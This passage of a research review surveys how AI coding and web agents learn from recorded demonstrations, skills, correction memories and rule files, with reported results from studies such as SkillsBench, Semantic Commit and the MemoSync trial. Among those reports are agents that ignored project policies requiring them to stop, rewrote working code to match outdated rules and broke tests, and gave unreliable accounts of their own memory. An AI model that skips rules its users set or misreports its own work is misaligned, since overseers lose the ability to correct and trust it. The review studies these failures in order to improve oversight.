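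People wrote the corrections for the web tasks, where success on unseen tasks rose from 14.1 to 20.9 per cent with GPT-4V, another OpenAI model. The baseline was the same model using a few hand-designed examples, so the gain could have come from the human corrections, the model's own rewriting, or both. In the simulated household, the average number of corrections the agent needed per demonstration fell from 0.74 in the first half of the series to 0.21 in the second, because it could consult the examples it had already stored.

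### Recorded workflows in products

Companies now sell a simpler version of the idea, which usually produces a *skill*. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions for one type of task, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent reads a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when they seem relevant.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show that the company added workflow recording to its browser extension on 18 December 2025. OpenAI released Record & Replay for its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to the blog article *Record and Replay* (2026). A month later, Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported that Anthropic was adding screen recording to its desktop app.

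In *Introducing Record & Replay*, OpenAI uses an expense report as its first example and promises an "inspectable, editable skill". OpenAI's *Record & Replay* instructions list what Codex drafts after watching: when to use the workflow, which inputs it needs, the steps, and how to verify the result. OpenAI advises users to name the variable inputs before recording and to add any hidden preferences afterwards, such as naming conventions and decision points. The choice between "Meals" and "Client entertainment" is one such preference.

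Anthropic's version also records the user's voice, so the employee could explain her choice of category as she makes it. A recording can last about ten minutes. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains that Claude then proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, and the user can read the text before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic does not retain the video and audio, but screenshots remain in the task until the user deletes it. Someone who deletes only the skill may leave pictures of the demonstration behind.

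Both products let a person read, correct and delete what the agent has learned. Neither company's instructions describe an equivalent of AgentRR's check functions. The verification step in a Codex skill is part of the text the agent reads, and an agent can fail to follow it.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Neither company's instructions give success rates for recorded skills. The nearest evidence comes from tests of written skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, ranging from office work to the natural sciences, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent.

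In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before attempting the task. It performed worse with these skills than with none.

| Agent and model | Change with selected skills (points) | Change with the agent's own skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

These results don't show that people write better skills than agents do. The researchers checked that people had written the task instructions but did not check this for the skills, so a model may have helped write some of them. Bad advice caused only part of the agents' loss. In some runs the agent never opened the skills it had written, and in others it wrote skills instead of working on the task. The agents also wrote their skills before trying the task, with no demonstration or finished run to learn from.

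*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that agent-created skills did help on another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, though less than human-written ones. Skills from outside the agent did better in both studies, but neither study tested skills drafted from a user's recording.

SkillsBench also suggests how to edit a draft. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, but comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. The selected skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. When Li, Liu and colleagues examined such failures, they found skills that prescribed a single correct but demanding procedure, with no guidance on when it was unnecessary or what to do if it failed. A person reviewing a recorded skill should therefore cut explanations the model does not need and state when the procedure applies.

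### Turning a correction during a task into a skill

A demonstration does not have to cover a whole task. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which lets a user intervene partway through a coding agent's work. It draws the agent's actions as a branching diagram with failed steps in red. The user can select any earlier step, give a correction and start a new branch from there, keeping the good work done before that point.

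One participant was building a web application that suggests meals, and disliked the colours and style the agent had chosen. He went back to the step before the agent began building and told it to settle the design with him first. VibeTrace compared the two branches and wrote a skill telling the agent to ask about the design before building when a project has a user interface and nobody has decided how it should look. In a later project, the agent found this skill and asked him about the design.

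The system does not store the corrected run itself as the lesson. It extracts a proposed change to the agent's skills that states when the change applies, what the agent should do differently and how it should proceed. The proposal can create, revise, merge or remove a skill, and it keeps a reference to the original run and feedback. A language model rates whether the lesson is correct and reusable. It then predicts the savings in tokens, time and tool calls, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and combines them:

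score = (tokens saved × time saved × calls saved)^(1/3)

Any negative saving counts as zero. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 0.001 and the score is 0.1, just enough to pass the threshold in the researchers' test. If the lesson would add tool calls, the score is zero whatever its other benefits. So if a user teaches the agent to run one more safety check, the system could discard the lesson. A safety check would fit better in TRACE, another system Yan and colleagues mention, which turns users' corrections into rules that software enforces while the agent runs.

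The evidence that the skills improve results is weak. After learning from 30 programming tasks, the agent attempted 20 new ones five times each. It succeeded in 68 of the 100 attempts, compared with 65 without skills, and the cost fell by 15.5 per cent. No person gave feedback in this test. When the benchmark's checker marked an answer wrong, the researchers sent a fixed hint to find the root cause more carefully.

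Twenty people took part in a test of the diagram, answering questions about what an agent had done and where it had failed. With VibeTrace they got 95 per cent right, compared with 76 per cent with an ordinary text log, and they took less than half as long. This is good evidence that the diagram helps people find the step to correct, but there is not yet good evidence that their corrections make the agent better at later tasks.

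### Who answers for a faulty demonstration

AgentRR gives much of the responsibility to the user, who makes the recording and audits the check functions. This is reasonable for a private recording, since the same person knows the task and sees the result. But a user who only reads a draft can easily miss what it lacks. The employee could approve every line of her train claim without thinking of client dinners. Trying the draft on a different case before saving it would be a better test.

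An outdated demonstration is harder to catch because it was once correct. The script often fails when a form changes, so somebody notices, but it keeps working when only the policy changes. If the finance department lowers the limit for client dinners from £70 to £50, the agent still fills in the same boxes for the £62 claim, and the claim passes the same checks. Somebody has to be responsible for each record after it is made. In a company, this should probably be the team that sets the policy, since the employee who made the recording may have left.

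When people share demonstrations, the person who runs one is not the person who understands it. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections and partners' inventories, too many to audit by hand. Feng and colleagues suggest that their store could show each recording's ratings, usage figures and whether someone has audited it. A high rating means the recording worked for other people, perhaps at companies with different rules. Anthropic tells users to review any skill they download before enabling it, but they are the least likely to know why each step is there.

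A fairer division would depend on what each person can know. The author can state when the demonstration was made, for which system and under which policy. The person who runs it can confirm that those conditions still hold and approve any irreversible step. The distributor can withdraw it when someone reports a fault. A withdrawn recording may still be useful as a warning, as in DeChant's idea of letting users add examples for the agent to imitate or avoid.

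As with the faulty aspirin record, withdrawing the original does not remove what the agent has since derived from it. Merged skills are harder to correct, because a person must decide which parts of each one to keep.

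## Storing corrections and rules: TeachMe and Semantic Commit

Guidance is a correction, preference or rule stated in words and kept for later tasks. The employee with the expense claim stores guidance when she adds an instruction about client dinners to her agent's plan. Guidance takes less work than a demonstration and can cover cases that nobody has demonstrated. But the agent has to interpret the words for each new task, and a new instruction can contradict one already stored.

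### MemPrompt and TeachMe

Two research systems from 2022 let users correct a language model in words and reused the corrections on similar questions. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) paired GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a table of its past misunderstandings. GPT-3 often misread what kind of answer a user wanted. For example, when a user wanted a word similar in meaning to "good", it gave "wood", which only sounds similar.

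In MemPrompt, the model answers a question and states how it understood it. For example, it may interpret a request for a word "similar to" another as a request for a homophone. The user can correct this interpretation without knowing the right answer, for instance by writing that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The software stores the question with the correction, and adds the correction to the prompt when a later question is similar enough to the stored one. A request for a word similar to "surprised" then produces "amazed".

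The tests used a program in place of real users. It supplied the right clarification after the model made a mistake, though in some runs it did so only half the time.

| Task | GPT-3 alone (%) | Recent corrections added to every prompt (%) | MemPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations, such as synonyms | 37 | 80 | 98 |
| Unscrambling words | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Moral judgements, corrections from a fixed list | 48.3 | not tested | 60.0 |
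| Moral judgements, corrections in free text | 34.4 | not tested | 45.2 |

For the two word tasks, the figures measure how often the model understood the question. When it did, its answer was almost always right too. Filling every prompt with recent corrections worked equally well on scrambled words but cost about three times as much. Moral judgements were harder because two situations can involve the same principle but share hardly any words. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority. With a standard search, free-text corrections raised accuracy to only 38.5 per cent. Reaching the 45.2 per cent in the table required a search method that Madaan and colleagues designed for the purpose.

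Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark applied the idea to facts in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022). Their system, TeachMe, answers science questions and shows a few statements that together imply each answer, so that a user can find the faulty one. In one dialogue, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, on the grounds that pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answered yes, this time on the grounds that magnets attract copper. When the user marked that statement as false, TeachMe changed its answer to no and stored both corrections. The second correction later helped it answer a question about a copper pan.

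For each new question, a keyword search retrieves up to five stored sentences. The software puts them in the context and makes the model build a separate explanation starting from each one. It then scores these explanations, along with one built without a set starting sentence, and gives the answer from the highest-scoring one. The model therefore tries every correction that the search finds, but it can still reject one.

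In the first test, a program supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a practice question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6 to 77.0 per cent in one collection and from 73.6 to 75.9 per cent in another. In the second test, eight people from the researchers' own institute each spent an average of 19 minutes teaching TeachMe, using five questions it had got wrong. On 26 other questions about the same five facts, its accuracy rose from 38 to 55 per cent. People's stored corrections changed the system's answers to questions they had not discussed with it, although the researchers had chosen closely related questions.

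In the second test, 41 of the 208 answers went from wrong to right and 7 went from right to wrong. One question asked which animal uses gills to breathe water. The search retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, and this irrelevant sentence altered the scores just enough to change the answer from salmon to penguins. Retrieval was also the main reason corrections failed to help. In 27 of the 50 failures that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined from the first test, the right fact was in the store but the search missed it.

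Neither system had a way to handle contradictory entries. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected contradictions to appear as a memory grew, because users can be inconsistent, have different situations in mind or disagree with one another.

### Finding the rules that a new instruction affects

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this problem. The name comes from software development, where a programmer "commits" a change to shared code and resolves any conflicts with other people's changes. The tool works on lists of short entries, such as a coding agent's rules, a game's design document or a chatbot's memories of a user.

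1. In advance, the software extracts the things and ideas that each entry mentions and links them in a graph.
2. When the user writes a new instruction, the software follows these links to rank the existing entries by relevance, and retrieves the most relevant.
3. A language model classifies each retrieved entry as a direct conflict, an ambiguous case or no conflict, and gives its reason.
4. The model proposes changes. It can rewrite or delete a flagged entry, leave it for the user to decide, or add a new one.
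5. The user accepts, edits or reverts each proposal, and can also change any entry by hand.

The "Check for Conflicts" button stops after the third step, so the user can see what an instruction would affect before anything changes. The "Make Change" button continues to the proposals.

The hardest conflicts to find are indirect. In one of the paper's examples, the user of an AI investment adviser becomes interested in cryptocurrency. The tool flags an older entry, which records that the user likes Warren Buffett's investment strategies. The entry doesn't mention cryptocurrency, but the model had learned in training that Buffett avoids it.

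### One new rule in a shop's memory file

In this invented example, a shop's customer-service agent has a memory file with six rules. The owner decides to stop refunding returns and writes a seventh rule.

| Rule | New rule simply appended | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer customers within one working day | Unchanged |
| 2 | Refund the full price of items returned within 30 days | Give store credit for the full price of items returned within 30 days. Refund the money only if the item arrived damaged |
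| 3 | Ask for a photo if an item arrived damaged | Unchanged |
| 4 | Close a return once the bank confirms the payment | Close a return once the credit is in the customer's account or, for a refund, once the bank confirms the payment |
| 5 | Sign replies "The Larch Street team" | Unchanged |
| 6 | Never give out a customer's address | Unchanged |
| 7 | Give store credit for returned items, not money | Deleted, because rule 2 now covers it |

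A customer returns an unwanted £40 kettle after 12 days. With the appended rule, the agent has instructions both to refund the money (rule 2) and to give credit (rule 7), and it may follow either. If it gives credit, the return stays open under rule 4 because there is no payment for the bank to confirm. When the agent goes through the open returns a week later, it may assume the customer is still waiting and refund £40 as well.

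Rule 2 is the direct conflict, and the owner would probably have noticed it herself. Rule 4 is an indirect conflict. It mentions neither refunds nor credit, and it conflicts only because store credit doesn't pass through a bank. A conflict check might also flag rule 3 as ambiguous. That rule can stay as it is, but it reminds the owner of a case she had forgotten. She decides that customers with damaged goods should still get their money back, a decision the software could not have found in the file. With the resolved rules, the agent credits £40 for the kettle and closes the return.

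### Testing Semantic Commit

To test conflict detection, Vaithilingam and colleagues prepared four lists of 30 to 65 entries each, along with 78 changes to them, and marked which entries each change affected. They measured recall, the share of real conflicts that the tool flags, and precision, the share of flagged entries that really conflict. If a tool flags rules 2, 3 and 4 in the shop's file when only 2 and 4 need changing, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.67.

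Semantic Commit's recall was 1.6 times that of a simpler method that gives the model the whole list to classify, and 2.2 times that of InkSync, which has the model write its edits straight away. But the whole-list method's precision was 1.6 times that of Semantic Commit, and the two tied on a score that combines both measures. Semantic Commit finds more conflicts largely because it flags more entries. The researchers chose this trade-off after trials in which users regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic and dismissed false alarms at a glance. The tool is meant for long documents, but it is unclear how well it would handle a list of several hundred entries.

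Twelve people then compared the tool with ChatGPT Canvas, a document editor with a built-in chatbot. Each person used both tools, adding three pieces of information to a list of 30 entries with each. Half of them always began by checking for conflicts without changing anything. With Semantic Commit, they individually triggered an average of 4 edits per task, compared with 0.65 in Canvas, and nine of them described a greater sense of control. They also took 5 minutes 41 seconds with Semantic Commit, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds in Canvas. The difference in reported workload was not significant, but with only twelve people, a real difference could easily go undetected.

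People still relied heavily on what the software flagged. In 18 cases Canvas found no conflict, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without looking further. Five participants using Semantic Commit skipped entries it had not marked. If it failed to mark rule 4 in the shop's file, many owners would overlook that rule.

The researchers counted a task as failed only if the participant ran out of time. They didn't score the finished lists for remaining conflicts or run an agent on them. The study therefore supports the claim that people review changes more actively with such a tool, but it doesn't show whether the agent behaves better afterwards.

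### Do memory files help coding agents?

Several studies from 2026 ran agents with and without stored rules, using the memory files of software projects, which are usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent generated using the method its maker recommends. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests. The figures below are averages over the four combinations.

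| Memory file | Change in success rate (points) | Cost per task (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.46 |
| Written by the agent | −2.0 | 0.56 |
| Written by developers | +2.4 | 0.55 |

Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. The difference between the two kinds of file is statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the developers' files were better than the generated ones, but not clearly better than having no file. The developers may have had help from a model, but Gloaguen and colleagues think their files were probably written or at least edited by humans, because they differed enough from generated text. On 300 tasks from better-known projects that had no file, generated files lowered success by 0.5 points and raised costs by about a fifth.

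The agents did act on the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. The code overviews in many files did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only what an agent couldn't learn from the project itself, such as an unusual convention.

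Passing tests is also a narrow measure of success. A team may write rules to keep its code consistent or easy for reviewers to follow, and a rules file can do this without changing the test results.

A smaller experiment by Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave similar results. It compared three conditions on tasks from three projects, with three attempts per task under each condition.

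| What the agent received | Claude Code: success (%) | Codex: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| The project's AGENTS.md | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Reference pages to open when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

In two of the projects, software had generated the reference pages, which were at least ten times as long as the AGENTS.md file. With 17 tasks, the experiment had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri's findings from the attempts that narrowly failed are more informative. The agents had chosen a poor design or made a subtle coding error, and no fact in the file would have prevented these mistakes.

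One line in one file did seem to help. It warned that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, which a newcomer to the project would also want to know. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only five tasks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules chosen by experts, so better results may not come from the rules' content. A fair test of a memory file should therefore include a third condition, where the agent gets a file of unrelated rules.

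### Vague rules and ignored rules

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined the wording of real memory files and checked whether agents had obeyed them. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from 621 versions of these files. It classified 69 per cent as explicit and 59 per cent as both explicit and concrete enough to act on. For 44 per cent, someone could also tell from the finished code whether the agent had complied, though hand checks suggest this figure is too high. For example, "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for errors and style) is a clear instruction, but the finished code may not show whether the agent followed it.

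Precise wording probably helps agents follow rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team that wrote broad rules at first and specific ones later, and reports that agents followed the specific ones more reliably. This was an observation from daily work, without a controlled comparison.

Voria and colleagues then used automatically written scripts to check 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made in real projects. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of the instructions every time the instructions applied, 37.3 per cent never, and 8.3 per cent some of the time. These figures are rough because half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and 27 of the 94 scripts that a researcher inspected did not check the rule correctly. Some accepted only the example given in the rule. However, the all-or-nothing pattern remained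 among instructions that applied to at least five changes. The study also did not compare these agents with agents that lacked the file, so some of the rules that agents "followed" may describe what they would have done anyway.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies about AI-written code and found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. When a policy added a step, agents sometimes complied. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 37 per cent of runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 40 per cent. When a policy required the agent to stop, because the project refused such contributions or reserved a step for a person, no agent complied in any run without extra prompting. The result for reserved steps is tentative because each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

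Agents can also stop following a rule as they work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance fell on average as an agent wrote more code in a session. File length made no detectable difference between 25 and 500 lines, so Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines may matter less than reminding the agent of a rule late in a long session.

Software can check rules that must hold, as AgentRR's check functions do. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports that ContextCov, a system that turns written instructions into automatic checks, raised compliance from 67.0 to 88.3 per cent.

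### Rules that outlive their reason

An agent that follows its memory file will also follow the parts that are out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file required one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify a way of reporting progress messages that the team had long since replaced. Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, which required four or five choices between the file's conventions and the code's.

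The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The software presents the memory file as instructions and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of them. The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal memory file, telling the agent to give existing code precedence over documentation and to report any disagreement between them. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent, and every run passed its tests.

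The sentence suits a file that is out of date with the code, the only case Xu and Wu tested. If a team writes a new convention in the file before updating the code, it would presumably make agents keep following the old convention. Reporting each disagreement is the more dependable part of the remedy, because it lets a person decide whether the file or the code is wrong.

These agents obeyed far more often than those Voria and colleagues studied. The difference may come from the setting, since Xu and Wu used small projects, short tasks and easily checked conventions, whereas Voria and colleagues relied on imperfect scripts and a wide range of real projects.

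A rule can also become unnecessary when the model improves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept a log of 118 mistakes by the agents that managed his personal files, along with the rule or check he had added after many of them. He later recreated five of the mistakes, with and without the fix, and ran each version three times on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent finished four of the five tasks. In three of them, the mistake did not happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent again forgot to update a count in the documentation, and an automatic check caught it every time. The sample is tiny and comes from one user, but anyone could test an old rule this way before deleting it, by repeating the task that prompted it without the rule and seeing whether the mistake returns.

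*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) automates tests of this kind to decide which rules a coding agent should keep. Agents followed a project's conventions far more often with the rules and skills Cortex built than with none, but the gain was small for Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed most of the conventions. The tests can also miss harmful rules. When Giampieri deliberately introduced some, Cortex tested them on tasks that mostly failed with or without them, so the results were inconclusive, even for a rule that had broken a task that otherwise passed.

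## Developers and a coding agent managing memory together: the MemoSync trial

A developer can read an entire memory file and still not know which rules the agent used for a given task. When the agent breaks a rule, she can't tell whether the rule was missing from its context, the agent ignored it, or the agent followed an older rule, and each of these faults needs a different fix.

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) presented an early design for showing a chatbot's memory on the screen. It turned each piece of a conversation with GPT-3.5 into a "memory object". Users could add, edit, delete or reorder these objects, or hide them from the model. They could also have the model condense several objects into a summary, or drag an object into another conversation to avoid repeating themselves. Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so the paper doesn't show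 whether this control helps users.

A coding agent that works on several projects for months accumulates far more stored memory than a developer can organize by hand. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for this situation. They interviewed 12 developers, ran a controlled trial with 132 people, and then gave the system to nine developers for a week.

### What twelve developers could not see

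The 12 interviewees regularly used coding agents on several projects. Each brought a recent project, with its conversation logs and memory files, and went through it with a researcher.

Eleven developers had memory files that they rarely read in full, and they couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. Ten looked at the agent's code only when the result was wrong. One opened the memories that Codex had saved and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how it had carried out past work. Ten had copied documents from one project to another with little revision, and the agent had often behaved unexpectedly afterwards.

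Seven developers had tried to check the memory by asking the agent what it remembered, which works only if the agent reports it correctly. Another common approach was to ask the agent to explain a mistake. When one developer asked an agent why it had ignored his setup, it apologised, promised to fix the problem and made the same mistake again.

All 12 participants wanted the agent to ask before it saved anything and to show which memory it was acting on as it worked. Nine wanted to see and change the selection of records before the agent started.

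Zhang and colleagues sorted these problems into four stages: changes to the store, the selection of records for a turn (the agent's work on one prompt), the use of those records during the turn, and their effect on the result. The interviewers had already organised their questions around these stages, so the categories didn't come from the developers alone. The individual complaints are stronger evidence because they concerned real logs and files.

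### Monitoring and control

The researchers took their framework from psychology. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided human memory into two levels. The object level learns, stores and retrieves information. The meta-level directs the object level and holds a model of it. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and *control* is the flow back down.

Nelson and Narens compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end of the line, so control needs monitoring to guide it.

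A student preparing for an exam monitors her learning by judging how well she knows each item, and controls it by deciding whether to keep studying that item. If she overestimates what she knows, she stops too early. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49 per cent of the items.

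With a coding agent, the two levels are split between the developer, who decides what the agent should remember and where those memories apply, and the software, which stores, retrieves and applies the records. The developer can monitor only what the software displays, so if it doesn't show which records the agent used, she has to guess what to correct.

### One rule through four stages

MemoSync gives every record one of three scopes: personal (all of a developer's work), project or session. Zhang and colleagues explain the system with a fictional developer, Ben, who is adding the payment service Stripe to an online shop that already accepts PayPal. One of the shop's records, M-07, requires the agent to store prices as whole numbers of cents, such as 1250 for $12.50. Programmers adopt such rules because computers store many decimal fractions only approximately, and the errors can build up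 in totals.

**Changes to the store.** After Ben types his request and before the agent starts coding, MemoSync proposes new records from the conversation, useful records from other projects, and repairs to existing records that conflict, repeat each other or look out of date. It has found a record that requires prices in decimal dollars. Ben keeps M-07 and retires the decimal-dollar record, which he can restore later. MemoSync saves only the changes he approves.

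One proposal comes from a record in a billing project, an instruction to recompute an order's total before creating a Stripe payment. MemoSync first generalizes this into the principle that the server should never trust a total sent by the customer's browser. It then rewrites the principle for the shop and shows Ben all three versions. He accepts the shop version as M-16, for this session only.

MemoSync lists the records proposed for the agent's context for the turn, with a prediction of how the agent will use each one. Ben can remove records, add others or ask for changes in ordinary language. He confirms six, including M-07.

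**Execution.** The agent has instructions to cite a record's number in its reply whenever it acts on that record. Ben can point to the number to read the record, or click a button beside it to stop the agent. When the agent cites M-16 but says it is taking the order total from the browser's request, which M-16 forbids, Ben stops it and writes a correction. The agent then recomputes the total and stores it in whole cents, as M-07 requires.

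**Audit.** In the next turn, Ben asks the agent to charge a test order and doesn't watch it work. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the agent's work and gives each selected record one of four verdicts: it shaped the work, the agent violated it, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. The audit marks M-07 as violated because the agent entered 12.5 instead of 1250. Ben opens the passage and marks the rule for enforcement. In the third turn, the agent enters 1250. Ben then adds a note to M-07 that Stripe amounts are already in cents, so the agent should not convert them twice.

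The agent's citations alone could have missed this violation, because an agent that forgets a rule is unlikely to cite it. But the audit runs on the same coding agent, so both may misread a rule in the same way. The "enforce" button keeps M-07 in the context for the next turn, but the agent can still break the rule. For payments, a shop would be safer with ordinary code that rejects any amount that isn't a whole number, as an AgentRR check function could.

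### The trial

Zhang and colleagues recruited people online who had used at least one AI coding assistant. They assigned 44 people to each of three conditions, balancing the groups for experience with agents and agent memory. All three groups used Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

| | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the store | The agent | The agent and the participant | The participant, who can edit records and approves the system's proposals |
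| What enters the context each turn | All the project's active records, from a store of up to 50 | The whole file | The records the participant confirmed |
| What the participant sees | A summary of the memory | The file | Each record, its scope and its reported use |

Automatic memory resembles the memory in consumer assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants in the automatic memory group could request changes in natural language but couldn't edit individual records.

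Each participant built two websites, one for renting apartments and the other for cars. The tasks came from FullStack-Bench, a benchmark that Lu, Ren and colleagues introduced in *FullStack-Agent* (2026). Each site took two sessions, and the second session added features such as booking or payment to the code from the first. The order of the sites varied between participants. Participants had to describe the requirements in their own words because the software prevented them from copying the brief. The median participant took 131 minutes to complete the whole study.

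The four sessions were worth 30 points in total. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the finished sites, sent requests to their servers and inspected their databases. It checked, for example, whether a visitor could filter the apartments and whether the database held payment details.

MemoSync participants scored an average of 17.9 out of 30 (59.8 per cent), compared with 15.3 (51.1 per cent) for the shared-file group and 14.3 (47.7 per cent) for the automatic-memory group. The test statistics imply that, counting ties as half, a randomly chosen MemoSync participant would outscore a randomly chosen person from the automatic-memory group about 84 per cent of the time, and one from the shared-file group about 75 per cent of the time.

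The researchers also ran the agent ten times on each session without a participant or any accumulated memory, and it scored about 50 per cent. The shared file and automatic memory therefore brought no clear gain over the agent alone, even though a person was also giving the agent further instructions. The comparison is rough and the researchers did not test it statistically, but it fits the small effects that Gloaguen and colleagues and Khatri found for memory files.

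Even with the extra proposals and audits, the agent used fewer tokens with MemoSync than with the other two methods. It used an average of 16.9 million tokens per participant with MemoSync, compared with 20.9 million with the shared file and 24.0 million with automatic memory.

### What participants knew about the memory

After each session, a questionnaire showed participants every record in the store. The researchers compared the answers with the system's logs and the finished code, using four measures.

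- *Memory alignment* is the agreement between what the agent stored and what the participant wanted it to store.
- *Monitoring accuracy* is how correctly the participant judged what the agent had stored.
- *Control accuracy* is how far the finished code followed the records as the participant wanted them.
- The *application gap* is the difference between how far the participant thought the agent had applied a record and how far it actually had.

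The first three measures have a part for the record's text and a part for its scope. For the text, a rating from 1 to 5 becomes a score between 0 and 1:

text score = (rating − 1) / 4

The participant supplies the rating for alignment and monitoring, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplies it for control. The combined score is the rating multiplied by the scope score, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a participant rates the stored rule about cents 4 because it is nearly what she wanted. Its text score for alignment is then 0.75. If she wanted the rule for one project but the agent stored it for all her work, the scope score is 0, so the combined score is also 0. If she gives the agent 5 for applying the rule fully but GPT-5.6 Sol gives it 2, the application gap is 3.

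| Average result | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alignment, text only (%) | 77.6 | 66.2 | 88.0 |
| Monitoring accuracy, text only (%) | 87.1 | 76.2 | 93.6 |
| Application gap (points) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Monitoring actions | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Control actions | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25.3 |

MemoSync differed significantly from both alternatives on every row. The results are weaker on the combined score, which also counts scope and was Zhang and colleagues' primary measure. MemoSync's combined alignment was significantly higher than the shared file's (69.0 compared with 50.0 per cent) but not significantly higher than automatic memory's (p = 0.101). The same was true of combined monitoring accuracy (74.3 per cent for MemoSync and 66.2 per cent for automatic memory, p = 0.110).

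A rule that the participant wanted but the agent never saved also did not lower the alignment score, because the questionnaire listed only records in the store.

Monitoring actions included opening the memory panel or expanding a record. Control actions included approving a proposal, editing a record or changing its scope. Although people with the shared file could edit it directly in a sidebar, they averaged fewer than one control action over all four sessions. The ratio between the groups implies about one action for every four people.

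MemoSync's counts are much higher partly because it stops and prompts developers for decisions. An approval click also takes less thought than finding and rewriting a faulty rule unprompted.

Even so, the groups did not differ significantly in the effort of monitoring and of control, which participants rated after each session on a standard workload questionnaire. A further test ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, though a smaller one remains possible. Usability ratings and the time people spent actively working also did not differ significantly.

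### Is monitoring the bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that monitoring is the main bottleneck when people and agents manage memory together. Control accuracy averaged at least 89.9 per cent in every group, so the code usually followed the records that participants wanted. Monitoring accuracy varied much more and was lowest with the shared file, which participants could read and edit in full.

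They supported this conclusion with a *mediation analysis*, which tries to divide an effect into the routes by which it came about. Here the effect was MemoSync's higher combined alignment score. One possible route was that MemoSync improved monitoring, which then improved alignment. A second ran through control. Anything left over was the direct effect. In simplified form, the analysis fits two equations:

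monitoring = constant + a × condition

alignment = constant + b × monitoring + d × control + c′ × condition

The condition is coded 1 for MemoSync and 0 for the comparison system. The improvement in monitoring associated with MemoSync is a, and the increase in alignment associated with each unit of improvement in monitoring is b. The indirect effect through monitoring is therefore a × b, and the direct effect is c′.

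Monitoring contributed an estimated 20.2 percentage points compared with the shared file (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 30.6) and 11.0 points compared with automatic memory, where the interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 21.5). Neither the effect through control nor the direct effect was significant in either comparison. Zhang and colleagues, who call the analysis exploratory, infer that alignment improved because people knew what the agent had stored, and not merely because MemoSync extracted better records.

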